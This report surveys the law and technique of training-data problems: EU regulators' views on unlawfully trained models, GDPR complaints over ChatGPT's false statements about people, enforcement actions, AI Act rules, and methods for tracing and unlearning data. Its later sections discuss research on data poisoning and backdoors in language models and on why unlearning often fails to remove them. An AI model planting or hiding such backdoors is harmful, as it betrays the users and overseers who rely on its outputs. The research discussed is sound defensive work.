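The EDPB considers three scenarios. Suppose a company scrapes a gardening forum, including its members' names, without a valid legal basis and trains a chatbot on the posts.

In the EDPB's first scenario, the model retains personal data and the company that trained it also runs the chatbot. Regulators must decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes running the chatbot unlawful too. If the company relies on legitimate interests to run the chatbot, the earlier breach counts in the balancing test, partly because the forum's members may not expect this use. If a regulator orders the company to delete the data, the company cannot keep processing it in the chatbot.

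In the second scenario, the model still retains personal data, but another business acquires and runs it. That business is responsible for its own use of the model and should check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. It should ask where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach, and check more thoroughly when the risks are greater. Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive. A buyer may struggle to find out more, because developers rarely publish their training data.

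In the third scenario, the company makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach does not affect the model's use. If customers type their names and addresses into the chatbot, the GDPR covers that data, and regulators judge its use separately from the earlier breach.

Anonymising a model could let a developer profit from an unlawful scrape. Regulators can still fine the developer for the training itself, or order it to erase the dataset or even the model. National law may go further. The EDPB points to an Italian rule against using data processed in breach of data protection law.

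The opinion guides regulators, and courts may disagree with it. None of its three outcomes depends on whether the chatbot gives good gardening advice.

### The duty of accuracy

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose it serves, and the EDPB's scraping guidelines apply this rule to a model's output as well as its training data. The guidelines recommend choosing reliable sources, recording when each page was scraped, and checking random samples for factual errors before training.

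Sampling is better at measuring errors than at removing them. If 10% of a billion records are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will usually estimate the error rate to within about 2 percentage points, but correcting that sample fixes only about 100 of the 100 million wrong records.

The privacy group noyb has used the accuracy rule in two complaints about ChatGPT. In April 2024 it complained in Austria that the chatbot kept giving a wrong birth date for noyb's founder, Max Schrems. TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'* reports noyb's claim that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said that doing so was impossible. The case moved to Ireland and was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

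The second complaint, from March 2025, is more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder a third. The story was false but included real details of his life. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that noyb wants a fine, deletion of the statement and further fine-tuning to prevent such errors. This case also went to the DPC, which was still handling it in October 2026.

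A model can make such errors even if its training data contains no false statements. If it has not learned a person's birth date, it may supply a plausible guess. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* distinguishes these inventions from reproductions of incorrect training data. Removing Schrems's real birth date from the training data would protect his privacy but could make a wrong guess more likely.

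Lawyers also disagree about whether an invented statement is personal data. Jansen thinks this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The EDPB accepted in its 2024 opinion that people may extract inaccurate personal data from a model, including data that the model has inferred statistically. ChatGPT's story about Hjalmar Holmen named him and included true details, so a reader could easily have taken it as fact.

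ChatGPT can now search the web and no longer calls him a murderer, but noyb argues that the false information remains in the system. The corrected answer may come from the search alone, so it does not show whether the false information has been removed.

In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information without valid consent and that ChatGPT had produced factual errors about people. OpenAI has since greatly reduced the personal information it uses to train new models, and the regulators consider the complaint conditionally resolved, according to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*.

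### Enforcement against Clearview, OpenAI and Meta

Clearview AI, an American company, scraped faces from websites and social media into a database that its customers can search with a photograph. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023 because it considered Clearview's activities outside the scope of UK law.

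The UK's Upper Tribunal reversed that finding in October 2025. It sent the question of whether the fine should stand back to the lower tribunal, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) explains. Clearview received permission on 19 December 2025 to challenge the ruling in the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Regulators in Italy, France and Greece have each fined the company €20 million, and the Dutch regulator has fined it €30.5 million.

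The objection to Clearview's software is that its database includes people who had not agreed to be in it. Making the software more accurate would not answer this objection, because a face search that never made a mistake would identify even more of those people.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, took the first major action against a chatbot when it temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported that the Garante announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis.

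A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, ruling that the Garante had no power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but it set up an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, before the Garante reached its decision. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stresses that the court did not find OpenAI innocent, and the ruling leaves open whether the training was lawful.

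The annulled fine had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). When the court ruled, the Garante had not yet said whether it would appeal.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has got companies to change how they train AI without fining them. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output. In 2024 the DPC also took X to court over the use of public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to permanently stop using EU users' posts for this purpose.

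A German consumer organisation tried to stop Meta's training just before it resumed. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused an injunction. It found, on a preliminary assessment, that Meta could rely on legitimate interests because it had no equally effective and less intrusive alternative, and because users could object or make their posts private. The court ruled in urgent proceedings, and only on Meta's plan for posts on its own platforms, where Meta could notify its users. A developer who scrapes other people's websites usually cannot notify the people whose data it collects.

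Individual complaints may bring only limited results. In the DPC's *Decision No 3454* (2026), a company told a complainant that it had not found their verified email address in its training data. The company promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content linked to their account, but these steps would not remove anything from existing models. The DPC treated the complaint as settled.

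Only 1.3% of European data protection cases end in a fine, according to noyb's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A business that buys a model therefore cannot take the absence of a ruling against its developer as evidence that the training was lawful.

### The AI Act's rules on training data

The EU's AI Act adds rules that do not depend on whether a dataset contains personal data. In 2026 the EU postponed some of them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The main rules on training data are:

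| Rule | Applies to | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| No untargeted scraping of faces to build facial recognition databases | AI systems that create or expand such databases | 2 February 2025 |
| Public summary of training content | General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Data quality and checks for bias | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
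| Protection against data poisoning | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

The ban on face scraping applies only to building facial recognition databases like Clearview's. It therefore does not cover a developer who trains an image generator on web photographs, although the GDPR still applies to those photographs.

The public summary describes the main sources of a model's training data, including the largest websites scraped, but does not list every page. A publisher could learn from it that a developer used its site, but individuals will rarely be able to tell whether a page about them was included.

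Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants and those that banks use to assess borrowers. Their training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison the data. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus delayed these duties, which would have started in August 2026, because the technical standards were not ready.

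As of December 2026, the rules in force limit one use of scraped faces and require some disclosure. The rules that deal directly with wrong, biased or poisoned data have not yet taken effect, and when they do, they will not cover most ordinary chatbots.

The Digital Omnibus also makes it easier to test for bias. Developers need to know people's ethnic origin to compare error rates between ethnic groups without guessing, but the GDPR restricts the use of such information. The AI Act originally made an exception mainly for high-risk systems. Caroli reports that the new law extends this exception to all AI systems, despite objections from civil society groups that the change would encourage more collection of sensitive data. De Smedt (2026) writes in *Digital Omnibus On AI* that developers may use the exception only where strictly necessary.

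Two further bans took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that create or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or intimate material without consent. The bans apply to what a system produces, so abuse images still need to be kept out of training data.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

A separate part of the Digital Omnibus package, which is not yet law, would amend the GDPR. The European Commission proposed a clause stating that companies may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. EU governments reduced the clause to an explanatory note in May 2026, restored it in September as Article 88 bis, and approved it on 21 October as part of their negotiating position. They still have to agree a text with the European Parliament, which had not adopted its own position by that date.

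Supporters can argue that the clause only confirms the EDPB's view that legitimate interests may cover AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports noyb's much more pessimistic reading, in which companies would be presumed to have an overriding interest and AI processing would generally be lawful. The European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) takes a middle position, in which the three-part test would remain but lawmakers would settle in advance part of what each company now has to prove. A developer might then find it easier to establish a legitimate interest in training, but would still have to show that it needed the data and that people's rights did not outweigh that interest.

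The two sides also describe the proposed definition of personal data differently. Critics cited by The Paypers say it would often exclude pseudonyms such as user IDs and tracking numbers. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says the current definition would stay, with a new article explaining when pseudonymised data counts as personal. Under that article, the same record could be personal data for a company that can identify the person but not for an independent recipient that cannot. A developer that received only records it could not link to a person might be able to train on them without a GDPR legal ground.

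### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair or deceptive business practices and has sometimes ordered companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. Other federal laws protect particular kinds of information, such as medical records held by hospitals.

US state privacy laws vary. California gives people rights to see and delete their data, but its law excludes much information that they have lawfully made public. A public post that falls under the GDPR in Europe may therefore have little protection in California. Illinois is stricter about facial data. Companies there generally need written consent before measuring a person's face, and people can sue without waiting for a regulator. Clearview has settled some of its American cases, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal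 uncertainty in UK and US*. In one settlement, approved in March 2025, the people whose faces it had collected received a claim to 23% of the company's value instead of a fixed payment, so the amount they get depends on how well the company does.

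## Removing data after a model has been trained

Deleting a photograph or a web page from a training set does not change a model that has already trained on it. The model keeps only its parameters, and no single parameter holds one person's photograph, so a developer cannot find the photograph and remove it. A model that has memorised a telephone number can still reproduce it after the developer has erased every file containing that number.

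To remove the effect of the data, the developer has to retrain the model or alter its parameters. Either way, someone must first identify the data, which is simple when a person asks a company to remove their account but much harder when the only clue is a suspicious answer from the model.

### Finding the examples behind an answer

The most direct way to find out whether an example caused an answer is to retrain the model without it and ask again. This takes one training run per example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a model with a single parameter w, removing one of n examples changes w by about

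g / (n × h)

Here g is the slope of that example's loss at the trained value of w, and h is the curvature of the average loss. Suppose the model predicts the average of its data, and the data consists of 99 points at 0 and one at 10. The trained w is 0.1. With squared loss, g for the point at 10 is −19.8 and h is 2, so the estimated change from removing that point is −19.8/200 = −0.099. That would leave w at 0.001, close to the value of 0 that retraining without the point would give.

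In a language model, h becomes a table with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, the table would have a billion billion entries, so researchers have to use rough approximations. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies have found that the estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove examples or change their weight.

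Part of the difficulty is that training examples have combined effects. If 250 documents plant a backdoor, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though removing all of them would prevent it. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on language patterns chosen because they plausibly depend on specific examples, and found that interactions between examples still played a considerable role. Its models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and each was trained only once, although influence estimates are known to vary between runs.

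Text matching avoids this mathematics. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for the longest passages that appear word for word in a model's output. It uses a sorted index, like a dictionary, so each comparison halves the part left to search, and finding a phrase among a trillion tokens takes about 40 comparisons.

Small changes to the wording can make the search less accurate. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke up the match, and OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

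A text search could find "vegetative electron microscopy" in an open dataset, but it couldn't find the cause of a model's general preference for Airbus or Boeing. A match is only a clue to the source, because many pages may contain the same phrase. Outsiders can't search training data that a company keeps secret.

Different attribution methods can also identify different training examples as influential. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data's influence. In a copyright case, a publisher would have reason to pick a method that shows its work influenced the model, while the developer would want one that shows little influence.

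### Retraining without the data

Retraining from scratch on the remaining data removes the unwanted examples' influence completely, but it takes about as much computation as the original training. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated) training, which gives the same guarantee with less computation. The developer splits the data into separate parts, called shards, and trains a model on each. Software then gives every question to all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

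Suppose a developer divides a million examples into 10 shards of 100,000 and trains a separate model on each. Deleting an example then means retraining only one model, which takes about a tenth of the computation of full training. Slicing reduces this further by training each model in stages, starting with one slice of its shard and adding the others one at a time. The developer saves the model's parameters before each addition, so deleting an example means repeating only the stage that added it and the stages after that. If there are 10 slices and every stage takes equally long, the developer has to repeat between 1 and 10 stages, or 5.5 on average, which is about 5.5% of full training.

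The saving shrinks when several requests arrive together, a limitation that *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out. If K deleted examples fall at random among S shards, the average number of shards to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

With 10 shards, 10 random deletions would affect 6.5 shards on average, and 50 would affect 9.9. A batch of 250 poisoned documents would almost certainly reach every shard, so sharding would not save the developer any retraining. However, each model would have trained on only about 25 of them. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, so sharding might prevent one from forming, although they did not test this.

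Sharding usually reduces accuracy somewhat, because each model learns from less data. Suppose a classifier's error rate halves whenever its training data grows tenfold, and training on the full million examples gives an error rate of 5%. Each of the ten shard models would have an error rate of 10%. Combining their answers corrects some of these errors, but not on questions that all ten get wrong. A subject with only 20 examples in the dataset would have about two in each shard, which may be too few for any model to learn it. A survey with the same main title, *Machine Unlearning* (2023), lists weaker generalisation among SISA's limitations. Every answer also takes more computation, because ten models have to run instead of one, and a developer has to choose sharding before training begins.

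Even full retraining fails if the developer has not found all the bad data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated. Deleting 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining did not remove the harm. If an attacker planted 1,250 documents in a language model's training data, deleting 80% of them would leave 250.

### Approximate unlearning and how to test it

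Most unlearning methods try to alter the finished model so that it behaves approximately as if it had been retrained. The common approaches are:

- training further on the remaining data, so that the influence of the deleted examples fades
- reversing the usual training step on the deleted examples, which raises their loss (gradient ascent)
- retraining only the last few layers of the network
- weakening the parameters that matter most to the deleted examples, as a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) does

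A model can still do well on deleted examples after they have been successfully removed. A good classifier recognises most photographs of cats that it has never seen, so it should still recognise a deleted one. Failing on that photograph would be a sign of damage to the model rather than successful removal.

Researchers usually test unlearning with a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. In the simplest version, the tester guesses that an example was used if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. Suppose the threshold wrongly flags 1% of examples that the model never saw. After perfect unlearning, it should flag 1% of the deleted examples too. A higher figure means that traces of them remain, but a figure of 1% may only mean that the attack is too weak to detect those traces.

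Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) devised a stricter test in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They poisoned the training data, trained a model on it, applied an unlearning method, and measured how much of the poison's effect remained. They tested eight methods on an image classifier and on a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 they had fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

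None of the methods matched retraining across the different kinds of poison. Training further on clean images worked fairly well against poison meant to lower general accuracy. With 1,250 of the 50,000 images poisoned, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%. Further training raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. The same method typically failed when the poison was meant to make the model misclassify particular images. Gradient ascent reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10% in the general-accuracy test, which is no better than guessing among ten categories. It helped against some other poisons in the image classifier, but not in GPT-2.

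In another test, Pawelczyk and colleagues added faint random noise to 1.5% of the training examples and recorded it. After unlearning, the model's sensitivity to small changes in the original examples still correlated with that noise, even with methods that had performed well against a standard membership inference attack. An auditor who relied on the standard attack could have wrongly concluded that the data was gone.

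The researchers suggest two reasons for the failures and support them with experiments on much simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of ordinary ones, so reversing their effect takes more steps. They also move it in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so more training on clean data would do little to move it back. Training on clean text may likewise do little to remove a backdoor with a rare trigger.

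The models were small by current standards, so the failure rates may not apply to commercial chatbots. But the test conditions favoured the unlearning methods. In practice, developers rarely have a full list of the poisoned documents, and 10% of the cost of training a large language model is still a lot of money.

### Later results

Later evidence is mixed. *MUBox* (2025) also gave unlearning methods the full list of poisoned images and found that their success varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. When the number of images with flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the classifier's accuracy. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning" for language models, and that poison is a good test because it shows whether the data's influence is gone or the model has only stopped repeating certain text. Its evidence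 on poisoning comes from Pawelczyk and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

The best results for unlearning are on backdoors in which a small patch on an image triggers a wrong label. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, SSD removed such a backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned data, while retraining without the identified examples failed. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved on SSD, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

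Retraining can fail where SSD succeeds because the unidentified poison is still in the data, so the model learns the backdoor again. SSD uses the known poisoned examples to find the parameters responsible for the backdoor and weakens them, which also disables the poison that nobody has found. This probably works best when a backdoor depends on a few parameters that do little else. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested SSD and seven other methods, and SSD did not remove their subtler poisons. A developer who knows what kind of attack took place may therefore have a usable remedy, but no method tested so far works against every kind.

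### Orders to delete models

Regulators can avoid the technical problem by ordering a company to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did this in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data. The order covered any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from the data, as the law firm Mintz (2024) explains. Three later settlements show how the FTC developed the remedy:

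| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Its photo app turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those people's photos, and models built with users' photos and videos |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its weight-loss app collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission | The children's data and any algorithms derived from it |
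| Rite Aid (2023) | The pharmacy chain misused facial recognition in its shops | The images and any algorithms or other products developed with them |

The FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete its models. WW also paid a $1.5 million penalty to settle the FTC's case. Rite Aid had to delete the images and algorithms and tell other companies to do the same, which matters because copies of a model remain after the original is deleted.

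Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, argues that orders to delete models trained on unlawful data can be grossly disproportionate. He calls their wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because one unlawful record among a billion would be enough to require a model's deletion, even if the record contributed nothing to the model's value or to any harm. He argues that courts should consider how culpable the company was, whom the deletion would hurt, and whether a narrower remedy would work. When he wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy, since the FTC's orders came from settlements.

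His objection is strongest for general-purpose language models, whose training sets almost certainly include some unlawful data. It is weaker for Everalbum, whose models were built from the photos at issue. A strict rule can also be applied without proving how much a particular set of records contributed to a model. A proportionate rule would require that proof, which regulators could rarely provide because influence estimates are so unreliable.

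The FTC has recently been more reluctant to order the deletion of data and algorithms. In March 2026 it settled with the dating service OkCupid, which it accused of giving an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos despite promising not to share them that way. The settlement bans OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but requires no deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that, on the day the settlement was released, FTC commissioner Mark Meador called such deletion one of "the more extreme measures" but did not rule it out.

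Clarifai, the company that received the photos, deleted them anyway, along with the face recognition models it had trained on them. It certified the deletion to the FTC in April 2026, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The deletion came almost 12 years after Clarifai received the photos in 2014.

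Other countries have used the remedy too. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC (2025), ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that estimated whether customers had enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store. Another company, Kakao Pay, had sent Alipay its users' data without proper consent. Most of those users did not use Kakao Pay with an Apple device. A model that scores customers for one purpose is easier to give up than a general chatbot, which may explain why regulators have mostly used the remedy on narrow systems.

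### Pirated books and LAION-5B

The Bartz settlement required Anthropic to destroy the book files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from those files. It did not require the company to destroy any models. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes an exception for material that the law requires Anthropic to preserve. Courthouse News gave the deadline as 30 days after the final judgment.

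One objector asked for AI models to be deleted as well. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the judge rejected this request as beyond the scope of the settlement. If Anthropic is right that it trained no commercially released model on the downloads at issue, deleting Claude would have punished the company without removing any of that data from its products.

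LAION-5B is a harder case because developers did train released models on it. LAION withdrew the dataset because it contained links to child sexual abuse material. The withdrawal protected developers who had not yet used the dataset, but it did not delete images that others had already downloaded or change the parameters of existing image generators.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the generators trained on LAION's data, was available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it in late August 2024. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using and sharing it. Even if a regulator orders a company to delete its copy, the regulator cannot recall the copies on thousands of private computers.

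An image generator trained on the cleaned dataset that LAION later released would not learn from the known abuse images, but it might still produce similar ones by combining what it learns from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. To prevent that, developers would have to leave out lawful material too, or block the output.

### What each kind of removal has to achieve

A victim of data poisoning mainly wants a behaviour to stop. A hospital, for example, needs its model to stop giving dangerous advice, whether or not traces of the poison remain in the parameters. Further training to suppress the behaviour may be enough, and sometimes little is needed, as with the backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German. But a developer who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether the backdoor has been removed or remains undetected.

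A mislabelled dataset usually needs correction more than deletion. Deleting the mislabelled handwritten pages in RVL-CDIP would have stopped them from misleading a classifier, but useful examples of handwriting would have been lost. Retraining on corrected labels made use of those examples. Some unlearning methods try to correct labels without full retraining. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) tested this on images whose labels had been swapped, for example between "cat" and "truck". The methods restored some of the lost accuracy, but none completely removed the effect of the swapped labels.

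If a company took a person's data without permission, that person may want it removed even if removal does not change the model's answers. It probably will not, since one person's photographs are a tiny part of a large training set. A filter that stops a chatbot from mentioning the person does not meet this demand, because the data still helped to set the model's parameters. The company can meet it by retraining the model without the data, or by leaving the data out of the next model and retiring the old one, although the second option may take years.

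The person also cannot check the result by questioning the model. A membership inference attack cannot prove that the data was removed, though it might detect a failure, so the best evidence is a record of which files went into each training run. The UK's data protection regulator expects developers to have effective ways of handling erasure requests and does not accept technical complexity as an excuse for failing to comply, according to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*. Developers who did not keep such records before training will struggle to show that they have complied.
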